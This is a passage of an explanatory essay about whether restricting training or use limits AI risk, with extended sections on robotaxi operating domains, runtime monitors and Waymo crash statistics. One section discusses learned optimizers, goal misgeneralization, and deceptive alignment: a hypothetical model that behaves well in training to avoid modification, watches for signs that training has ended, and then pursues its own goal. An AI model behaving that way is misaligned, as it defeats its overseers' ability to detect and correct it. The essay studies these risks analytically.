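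*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two thresholds with different causes. The first arises because memorizing takes longer as the tasks become more diverse, while the general method takes roughly the same time to form regardless, so it can form before the model memorizes the tasks. The second probably arises because a model can store and retrieve only so many tasks.

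If speed is what matters, longer training might reverse the result. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), models trained on diverse enough tasks first learn a general solution, then replace it with a specialised one. The more diverse the tasks, the longer the general solution lasts. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the general solution as an unfinished approximation of the memorising one. On this view, a model's method depends on when its developers stop training as well as on how varied the tasks are. Raventós and colleagues had looked for such a reversal by training a smaller model four times as long, but the threshold did not move. A quick reversal is therefore unlikely, though a slow one remains possible.

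### A planner trained on a single game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning algorithm built in. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal activity where it would later push the boxes, far more accurately than classifiers given only the board. The researchers could steer the network's moves by altering these internal plans.

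Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and removes stretches that run into obstacles. The researchers identified 59 memory channels that hold these paths. Erasing those channels' contents reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They found the same main components in four other networks trained separately.

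Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and found that its internal values differ slightly from its training reward. Training penalised every move, but the values the network assigns to paths don't depend on length. It favours short paths only because they connect sooner. The mismatch is harmless, but the finding shows that a learned optimizer can arise in a system trained on one game with fixed rules and four possible moves.

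This does not strictly contradict the simple model, because nearly every Sokoban puzzle needs its own solution, which makes N enormous despite the simple format. But it does show that a narrow subject or a tidy interface is not enough to prevent search. For example, restricting a driving system to one city removes many roads from its inputs but may leave most of the traffic situations that call for different responses.

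Much less is known about larger systems. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal.

### How narrow training can hide the wrong goal

Restricting training may also make an agent more likely to learn the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the training situations do not distinguish the intended goal from others, most goals that fit them will be wrong. In the maze with red doors, including some blue doors in training would have penalised the agent for seeking red things.

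*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measured this effect by training a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, where going to the corner worked as well as going to the cheese. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the mouse only on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests, while 1% was enough in a third game.

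A short proof in the paper shows why rare conflicts between the two goals may not be enough to rule out the wrong one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the goals conflict in a fraction α of training cases, a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those cases, and so at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible score, the wrong policy can pass as good enough when α ≤ ε.

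The researchers got better results by repeatedly training on mazes where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible result. In the corner game, every version of this method they tried worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese outside the corner. The method makes unusual cases more common in training, which is the opposite of restricting training to typical cases.

The experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not show that the mouse searched internally for a way to reach a goal. Together with the argument about search, though, it suggests that narrower training may make a learned optimizer less likely to arise, but that if one does arise, its goal is more likely to be wrong.

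### Restricting training and restricting use

The biggest difficulty for the argument is that any pressure for or against search acts during training, whereas a geofence, an allowlist or a menu acts once the model is in use. Putting a general-purpose language model behind a booking page with two menus does not change its parameters, so it keeps whatever abilities or goals it acquired in training. The same is true of the constrained language-model agents discussed later.

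One reply is that restricting use makes it possible to restrict training too. If the booking page allows only 18,250 combinations of city and date, its developer could store an answer to each instead of using a language model. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system which learns the answer to every input separately can never be a learned optimizer. In less extreme cases, a small model trained only for the job might be enough. Restricting use brings this benefit only if the developer builds the smaller system, and adapting a broad model is often cheaper, as described earlier.

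It may also be hard to learn a narrow task from narrow data. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to decide whether the number of ones among 16 relevant digits was odd or even. Of 40 networks trained on this task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training also included four easier tasks, each using four of the 16 digits, 27 of 40 learned it. Michaud et al. call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad corpus of text, so narrow data is enough for some purposes.

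A developer could instead train broadly and then remove what the job does not need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two skills, deleting the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep. A little retraining could often bring back part of the unwanted skill. Removal worked better after extra training that pushed the influence of whole neurons towards zero. These tests concerned skills, and the same procedure might not remove a hidden goal.

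A small model is also not necessarily less likely to use a general method. Hubinger and colleagues argue that larger models can represent more kinds of algorithm, including search, but that limited size favours compact procedures over long lists of answers. In the regression experiment, the smaller transformer switched to the general method somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 training lists, about an eighth of the number the larger one needed, presumably because it had less room to memorize.

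The other reply is that restricting use limits the situations in which a hidden goal could affect behavior. If people use the simulated mouse only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, its wrong goal does no harm. The error bound in the previous section also applies here, since it covers wrong outputs whatever their cause. This is probably the better argument for gates, because it does not depend on what happened in training.

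Restricting inputs works least well against a model that behaves well in training only to avoid being modified, a hypothetical case that Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Such a model would look for signs that training had ended. A gate could keep out unfamiliar messages, but the model might notice that it had been running longer than before, had accumulated more memories, or was no longer having its parameters updated. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could remove every such difference, and doing so would prevent the system from working on truly new problems. Even a model that could not tell training from use might gain by randomly acting on its own goal some of the time.

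## How a robotaxi's operating limits are written and enforced

A robotaxi company that wants to limit the situations its cars meet has to write down the conditions in which they may drive and give each car a way to detect whether those conditions hold.

### The written domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain, or ODD, comes from J3016, a driving automation standard from the engineering body SAE International. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. These can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A driverless robotaxi is at level 4 of J3016's automation levels, where the system drives without relying on a person to take over, but only inside its ODD, while a level 5 system could drive anywhere.

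Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 does not define "operating condition" or "restriction", so two engineering teams can interpret the same operational design domain (ODD) differently. The paper instead describes the world by attributes, such as road type, each with a set of possible values. A statement such as "road type = motorway" is then true or false at any given time and place. An ODD specification is a finite list of such statements, and the ODD is the possibly infinite set of situations that satisfy all of them. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is below 60 km/h.

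The International Organization for Standardization published a standard set of attributes in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). It has three main groups:

- Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as zones, lanes, signs, road surfaces, junctions and roadworks. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery even though they change.
- Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, lighting and data connections.
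- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

The standard also requires objective boundaries. A limit of 5 mm of rain an hour meets this requirement, while "no heavy rain" does not.

A geofence restricts only location. Two taxi services with the same boundary on the map can have very different ODDs if one of them also drives at night, in snow or on faster roads. A short ODD for a taxi in an imaginary city might read:

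1. The car uses only mapped streets inside the ring road.
2. It never exceeds 50 km/h.
3. Every trip starts and ends between 6 am and midnight.
4. Rain is no heavier than 5 mm an hour, and there is no snow.
5. There is no standing water on the road.
6. Pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles may be present.

These rules don't specify how often each condition occurs. They would allow both a fleet that makes one trip in a hundred after dark and one that works mostly in the evening, though the error bound described earlier could differ greatly between the two. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* therefore treats a careful description of how often each input occurs as a key requirement when engineers define an ODD.

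### Four ways to keep a car inside its domain

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, a 2020 paper by Magnus Gyllenhammar and colleagues, proposes four general strategies for making sure that a vehicle does not leave its ODD. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of a Swedish project on the safety of automated vehicles, summarises them. Applied to the imaginary taxi, they are:

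- Build the limit into the driving feature. If the software cannot command more than 50 km/h, the car needs no separate check of that rule on the road.
- Check the condition before accepting the trip. The service can refuse a ride that would end after midnight.
- Fix the condition in advance. The company can mark the streets inside the ring road on its map once and use the result for every trip.
- Measure the condition with sensors during the trip. The taxi has to do this for rain and standing water.

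Sensors are the most error-prone of these methods, so a company may prefer to use a map or a schedule instead where it can. For example, it could close every underpass to its cars whenever the forecast includes rain, rather than rely on each car to recognise a flooded one. The cars would then also avoid many dry underpasses.

### Enforcement during a trip

Enforcement begins when the route is planned. NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes a vehicle map format that lets a company attach permission for automated driving to individual road features. The permission can depend on the time of day or the day of the week, so a motorway feature might be available only outside peak hours. A route planner can then search only roads that are open to the system at the expected time. If it finds no such route, or if the forecast rain exceeds the limit, the service declines the trip.

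A robotaxi has to keep checking that it is within its operating limits while it drives. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) divides the variables to monitor into the state of the road environment, the system's own behaviour, and the state of the vehicle, such as tyre pressure. Some of these are easy to predict. For example, a simple physical model can use the car's position, speed and acceleration to forecast whether it will still be within the road limits a few moments later. The paper proposes alerting a human driver with a standard warning and a critical one, each with its own probability threshold. A driverless taxi would have to send such warnings to its planning software or to remote staff.

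The next step is to respond when an operating condition will soon no longer be met. In Warg's example, a truck driving itself on a highway asks the user to take over when it detects that its ODD will end ahead because of an obstacle or the weather. If the user does not, the truck slows to a standstill in its lane. The handover is hazardous because the user and the truck may each act as if the other is driving, or the user may have to take control before they are ready. A taxi with nobody at the wheel avoids these hazards but has to bring itself to a stop.

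Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition and notes that its form depends heavily on the ODD. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society called the term ambiguous in a 2022 post. "Stable" and "stopped" could describe both a vehicle in a car park and one in a lane with traffic behind it, though stopping in the car park is usually much safer.

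The fallback also takes time. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres to stop. To stop this gently before a flooded stretch, it has to detect the water from more than about 48 metres away. Finding a safe place to pull over may take much longer.

If the car does not detect that it has left its domain, it may not carry out the fallback. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a car that can still drive outside its domain but can no longer make a safe stop. The car may seem to work normally until another fault occurs, and whether it can then stop safely may depend on luck. Near a boundary, a car could cross in and out many times without detecting it. In the imaginary city, this could happen when rainfall fluctuates around 5 mm an hour. The company could reduce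 the problem by suspending service at 4 mm and resuming only when the rain falls below 3 mm, though it would lose some trips that its rules allow.

Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, accept that some exits from the ODD will be unexpected. They say the car must then identify the problem quickly and respond, and that some risk will always remain. The ISO standard does not cover requirements for monitoring the ODD's attributes, so a company can follow its format for writing an ODD and still lack a reliable way to check whether the car is within it.

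### Permitted inputs and familiar inputs

Even if a car detects every exit from its ODD, it can still meet permitted but unfamiliar inputs, like the rare European road sign described earlier. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a monitor can check: whether the operating conditions are inside the ODD, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model's internal activity or output shows signs of a mistake, which can happen on familiar inputs too.

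The researchers tested a monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position and angle within a defined approach cone. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing synthetic training set were inside the cone, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

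The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the cone. The familiarity monitor compared four properties of each image, including brightness and colour saturation, with their usual range in training. The error monitor compared the model's internal activity with the patterns that had accompanied correct detections. The table shows the results on 2,212 new images. The first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

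| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Right answers refused | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct answers that the error rate among the remaining images hardly fell. The ODD monitor did little better than rejecting images at random. The model was wrong on about 22% of the images that monitor rejected, compared with 20% of all images, so leaving the approach cone was a poor predictor of error in this test. Dario and colleagues conclude that with these monitors, the system is available too seldom for safety-critical use.

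A second test added artificial fog, blur and other defects to the images. The written ODD excluded fog, but the ODD monitor could not detect it because the dataset had no weather records. The familiarity monitor rejected about 95% of the images with the heaviest fog, although the model would have been right on most of them. But it caught fewer than one in six of the model's errors on images with a medium level of frosted blur, which raised the model's error rate to 38.6%.

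### Conditions that are easy or hard to check

Some gates need only compare numbers. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight, because the aircraft has no sensor for it. The model uses 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second over 25 time steps. Its ODD sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The gate checks all 350 values against these limits, applies any rules that combine parameters, and marks the estimate invalid if a check fails.

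Valot and colleagues let engineers narrow these ranges where training data are scarce or the model performs poorly, so that the permitted inputs are closer to those seen in training. A permitted input can still be unfamiliar, because 14 individually ordinary values can form a combination that never occurred in training. The design includes a separate learned detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it uses unsupervised learning, which the aviation standard the project follows does not yet cover.

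The taxi's rule against standing water is as short as an altitude limit, but no sensor on the car measures standing water directly. Software has to infer it from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software can mistake a reflection for water, or water for a reflection. If it was trained on the same recordings as the driving model, it may fail on the same scenes. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, leave neural detectors out of their method partly because a learned detector would need its own operational design domain (ODD).

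The table sorts five situations for the imaginary taxi. The last column assumes that the developer collected its data on ordinary days in and around the city.

| Situation | Permitted? | Can the gate tell? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist passes on a mapped street on a dry afternoon | Yes | Yes, from the map, clock and rain sensor | Many examples |
| A passenger requests a ride to a street just outside the ring road | No | Yes, from the map, before the trip | Many similar streets |
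| Rain increases from 3 to 8 mm an hour during a trip | No | Yes, after a short delay | A few examples |
| Deep water remains under a bridge after the rain has stopped | No | Only by interpreting camera and lidar data | None |
| Two people carry a large mirror across a dry street | Yes | Yes, every rule is satisfied | None |

Refusing the ride beyond the ring road reduces coverage, even though the model could probably have handled the street. The flooded underpass is the hardest case for the gate because the rain sensor reads zero when the car arrives. The gate makes no mistake with the mirror, but the car may still detect a street that is not there or miss the people behind the glass.

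### Deriving the domain from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development, before they know how the conditions interact. Christensen and colleagues instead derive it afterwards from recorded operation. Each recorded condition xᵢ gives any new condition x a closeness score between 0 and 1:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ²/2)

Here dᵢ is the distance between x and xᵢ, divided by a width that the method sets from neighbouring records. The method then combines the scores from all N records:

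α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose the records contain drives in 2 mm and 4 mm of rain an hour, the width is 1 mm and the threshold is 0.5. Rain of 5 mm then scores 0.61 and is inside the domain, while rain of 6 mm scores 0.14 and is outside. Engineers choose how many genuine conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, and the method uses held-back records to set the threshold. If they also supply conditions they know to be unsuitable, the method shrinks the widths until those conditions fall outside.

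This method can account for combinations of conditions that separate ranges would miss. If the records include dry nights and wet days but no wet nights, separate ranges for rain and time of day would still allow a wet night. The derived domain would exclude it if the widths were small enough.

But a domain derived from the training data cannot be an independent check on those data. In the landing study, the researchers compared the images with a separate written domain and found that 36% were unsuitable. A derived domain could have included the same images as normal operation. It would also exclude useful conditions because nobody had recorded them.

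*Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* defines the domain by safety instead of similarity to past data. Its monitor treats the system as a black box and learns to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe. Safety is closer to what a passenger cares about, but the monitor may miss dangers that were absent from the runs it learned from.

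### What a finite list leaves out

Both data-driven methods still depend on what someone chooses to record. If the records have no entry for mirrors, the derived domain will allow the mirror on any dry street that resembles the others.

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes an ODD as an attempt to turn an open world into a closed one by making assumptions, which may be false. It suggests that only a maximally cautious design might eliminate the resulting risk, but that such a design would compromise mobility. ISO likewise accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the area where a vehicle operates, and calls for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves its ODD. These manoeuvres do not help with the mirror, because the car never leaves its ODD and nothing triggers them.

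The company could add a rule against mirrors, but it would need a way to detect them, and the rule wouldn't cover the next surprise. A rule against "anything unusual" would cover every case in principle, but to enforce it the car would need a general detector of unfamiliar inputs, which has the limits described earlier.

Warg proposes listing the possible outcomes instead of the possible situations. Developers set a maximum frequency for each level of harm, then divide all incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and limit how often each type may occur. Unlike a list of situations, this list can be complete by definition, because it includes a category for all other incidents. Developers no longer have to foresee every cause of a collision, such as a mirror, but they must show that collisions from all causes stay within the limits. The ODD cannot supply that evidence,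 so they need data on how often dangerous situations occur and how the cars respond, including crash records from working fleets.

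## Crash records inside the service area and in new cities

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. That works out to about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, and 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

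### The human benchmark

Waymo estimates a benchmark human crash rate from police records and state mileage data for the counties where it operates. The benchmark counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because crash rates vary within a county, Waymo weights each small area by how many miles its cars drive there. For example, if its cars drove half their miles downtown, where people have 6 injury crashes per million miles, and half in suburbs, where they have 2, the benchmark would be 4, even if most human driving took place in the suburbs.

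Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar pattern with a different method. The researchers read company reports of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

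### Separating the limits from the driver

The human benchmark comes from the same districts where Waymo operates, so avoiding dangerous districts doesn't improve Waymo's results in the comparison. Its other limits still could. For example, Waymo restricts its service during storms, but the human crash rate includes them because the human mileage data give only yearly averages.

Avoiding bad conditions probably explains little of the 82% reduction. For it to explain the whole reduction, at least 82% of human injury crashes would have to happen in conditions that Waymo avoids. But in Teoh and colleagues' data, 94% of human crashes happened on dry roads. Waymo didn't avoid the night either, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

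Speed is harder to rule out as an explanation. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests Waymo's cars used slower streets than most drivers in the same urban areas. Slower crashes tend to cause fewer injuries, but the researchers could not measure this effect because they had no mileage by speed limit for either group.

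Many of Waymo's cars also have nobody inside to be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the more serious crashes of driverless and human-driven cars between 2021 and 2024. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This matters less for Waymo's overall result than it might seem, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied.

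Even a perfectly matched benchmark would not show how much of Waymo's crash record is due to its operating limits and how much to the quality of its driving software. The record contains no miles outside those limits, and the software may do well inside them partly because Waymo prepared it for those streets.

Operating limits do not ensure that a driverless car drives well, however. Cruise, another robotaxi company, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco, but stopped in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues classed 35% of Cruise's crashes as serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They had no mileage for Cruise, so they could not tell whether its cars crashed more often than Waymo's.

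### Stability from city to city

If changing cities were a serious distribution shift for Waymo's software, Waymo's crash rate should vary between cities. The table shows injury crashes per million miles through June 2026.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
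| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |

The human crash rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times the rate in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate in San Francisco is only 1.2 times its rate in Phoenix. Waymo's highest rate is in Los Angeles, where the human rate is fairly low. The differences between Waymo's rates may be due to chance. The rates are based on 52 crashes in Phoenix, 55 in San Francisco, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. If the true rate were the same in all five cities, differences at least this large would occur almost one time in five, according to a chi-squared test.

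This is good evidence that Waymo's performance is stable across the places it has chosen to serve, but weaker evidence that those places are very different. Teoh and colleagues averaged human driving over each whole urban area and found injury-crash rates from 1.27 per million miles in San Francisco to 1.73 in Los Angeles, a much narrower range than in Waymo's benchmark. San Francisco has the highest human rate in Waymo's benchmark and the lowest in theirs. Waymo's weighting towards the districts where its cars drive probably explains much of the difference. That weighting gives the fairer comparison for Waymo's streets, but the apparent contrast between cities depends heavily on how researchers draw the benchmark.

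Some of the records are also short. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where the human benchmark is 0.22 per million miles. By the rule of three described earlier, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.35, which is higher than the benchmark. Los Angeles, with no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles, gives a much tighter limit of about 0.045.

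Waymo was also expanding its service areas within Austin, Atlanta and the Bay Area in 2026. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in the December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 versions of its crash record. The June version added about 27 injury crashes and 50.7 million miles to the March version, a rate of 0.53 crashes per million miles. The newly opened streets therefore did not push up the overall rate, though they may have been too small a part of the mileage to do so.

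### Pricing a city with no record

An insurer has to price a company's liability coverage in a new city before the company has driven there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researcher, tests how well crash records from existing cities help set that price. It uses 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. These include minor crashes that injured nobody, so the crash rates are much higher than those above. The rates are also about ten times the rate of liability claims in an earlier insurance study.

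Insurers usually combine a city's own record with the average of all cities:

estimated rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z is between 0 and 1 and increases with the amount of experience in the city. In Jang's data, it ranges from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix. Phoenix has the most miles of any city, but its estimate still gives more weight to the average than to its own crash rate. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles and the average was 5.59, so its estimate is 0.46 × 2.90 + 0.54 × 5.59, or about 4.4.

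For a new city, Z is zero and the simple method gives the average. Jang tried to do better by giving more weight to similar cities. The method divides seven cities into 5,239 small hexagons and describes each by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past crashes. A neural network learns to turn these descriptions into points, placing hexagons with similar human crash rates close together. Averaging the points gives one for each city, and the similarity of two cities at distance d is

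S = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical cities score 1. Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Austin scores 0.91 with Phoenix.

Jang tested several models by fitting each one to three cities and predicting the number of crashes in the fourth, leaving out each city in turn. Each model's score is the sum, over the four cities, of the log probability it gave to the actual number of crashes, so scores nearer zero are better. A model that assumed the same crash rate in every city scored −133. It did worst on Phoenix, where the other three cities' combined rate predicts about 345 crashes and Waymo reported 134. A model that let rates differ between cities, but ignored which cities were alike, scored −28. The model that learned the similarity between cities scored −30, and two simpler measures of similarity did about as well.

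The test therefore shows that an insurer should expect new cities to differ, but it doesn't show that measured similarity helps predict how they will differ. Four cities may be too few to tell. Jang estimated from simulations that, if similarity does matter, about twelve cities would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage over a simpler measure.

### Two problems with the estimates

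Jang did not have mileage by city for the exact period of the crashes, so the paper estimates a total of 116 million miles and splits it among the cities by their shares of all Waymo driving through December 2025. Those shares include the early years, when Phoenix had most of the service, so this method overestimates recent mileage in Phoenix and underestimates it in the newer cities.

EVMagz lists Waymo's miles by city through June 2025. The last two columns below, included as a check, come from subtracting those miles from Waymo's published totals through March 2026. The crashes cover a slightly longer period than these miles, so the corrected rates are somewhat too high.

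| City | Crashes | Jang's miles (millions) | Jang's rate | Miles from Waymo's totals | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 37.2 | 6.8 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 34.2 | 3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 35.4 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

With the corrected miles, Austin no longer has the highest rate, and the highest city's rate is 1.7 times the lowest, down from 3.5 times. Cities still differ, since the rates in the other three would predict about 206 crashes in Phoenix, well above 134. But the original figures made Waymo's performance seem much less stable across cities than it was.

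The other problem affects the forecasts for new cities, which all lie below the lowest rate observed in any existing one.

| New city | Most similar existing city | Forecast rate | 95% interval | Forecast with software term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |

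The likely cause is that the formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. Jang's model calculates the logarithm of the crash rate by adding a base level, the measured features of the city, an effect for the city and an effect for the software version. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, the software effect is 1.81, which multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or about 6. The base level alone gives roughly 1 crash per million miles, close to the forecasts. Adding the software effect raises this to about 6, close to the observed average. The last column of the table includes this factor.

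Without the term, the forecast is for an average of software versions rather than the one on Waymo's cars. Waymo does not publish miles by version, so the large effect may partly reflect how the paper divided miles among versions and does not necessarily mean that this version is dangerous.

An insurer who used the published forecasts would probably charge too little. Jang treats one crash in the first million miles as roughly what the model expects, whereas existing cities averaged more than five. The intervals are also too wide to help much with pricing. Miami's upper limit is about 250 times its lower one, so an insurer could use the forecast to justify almost any price. The interval should shrink quickly once cars are on the road, which is a reason to open a new city with a small fleet.

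### Learning to drive in a new city

A developer can also change the model to suit the new city. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a simulated driver to imitate people in Boston and then tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in 42% of the nine-second test scenes and drove off the road in 36%.

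The researchers then built a simulator from Singapore's map, with its speed limits and typical traffic density. Copies of the driver practised there together. They were rewarded for reaching their destinations and penalised for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty kept them from drifting too far from the human style learned in Boston. After this practice, the success rate was between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training the researchers used. Departures from the road fell to about 1%.

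The driver improved much less in Singapore when it practised the same way on Boston's map instead of Singapore's. Imitating 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore also did worse, with a success rate of 55%. The new city's map seems to supply much of what the driver lacks, and a map is far cheaper than recordings of expert driving.

These tests did not include cameras or the physical handling of a car, and every moving vehicle in the main tests ran the same software. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the driver is ready for real roads, and a failure rate of 6% or more in nine-second scenes would be far too high for a taxi. Their result supports the limited claim that software can adapt to new road layouts without local demonstrations. Local driving customs and places missing from the map remain difficult. Wang and colleagues also note that Wayve, a British self-driving company, found that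 a large model could drive without local training in cities close to those in its data, but needed demonstrations where traffic was distinctly different.

### What riders go without

A geofence can exclude a larger share of trips than of places, because both ends of a trip have to be inside it. If 60% of the places people travel to and from were in the service area, and the two ends of each trip were independent, only 36% of trips would qualify. Expanding to cover 70% of places would raise this to 49%. Real trips are often local, so the actual shares would be higher, but the example shows how a modest expansion can add proportionally more trips than places.

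Limits on roads and weather also make a taxi service less useful. A taxi that cannot use freeways has to take a slower route or refuse a long trip, and one that stops for floods or snow is unavailable when walking is most unpleasant. The crash record cannot be used to judge safety in snow, because the cities it covers get little. Waymo has since begun carrying the public in Denver, which has snowy winters.

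Waymo's service area has grown quickly. Earlier in 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon cover more than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities, and Denver, San Diego and Tampa later brought the total to 14. On October 14, it opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month, it began adding nearly 250 square miles within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). The Los Angeles service now reaches Torrance. In November, The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reported that the San Diego area had grown by 80%.

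Sometimes the company, rather than the regulator, limits where its cars operate. In August, California approved Waymo service throughout the Bay Area, in Sacramento and from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company said it would expand gradually, so for a time, at least, some people in approved areas will lack rides.

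None of these figures measures coverage, but trip counts show that a restricted service can be useful to many people. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Waymo was providing more than 400,000 trips a week in six metropolitan areas in February and aimed to pass one million paid trips a week by the end of the year.

### A driver that needs few limits

Tesla is the company most closely associated with trying to build a driver general enough to work almost anywhere, instead of preparing for each city separately. Its customers' cars can supply training data from a far wider range of roads than a taxi fleet can. In terms of the error bound described earlier, broader training makes fewer inputs unfamiliar, so the driver relies less on a gate. A general driver could also serve towns too small to justify mapping and testing for a local fleet.

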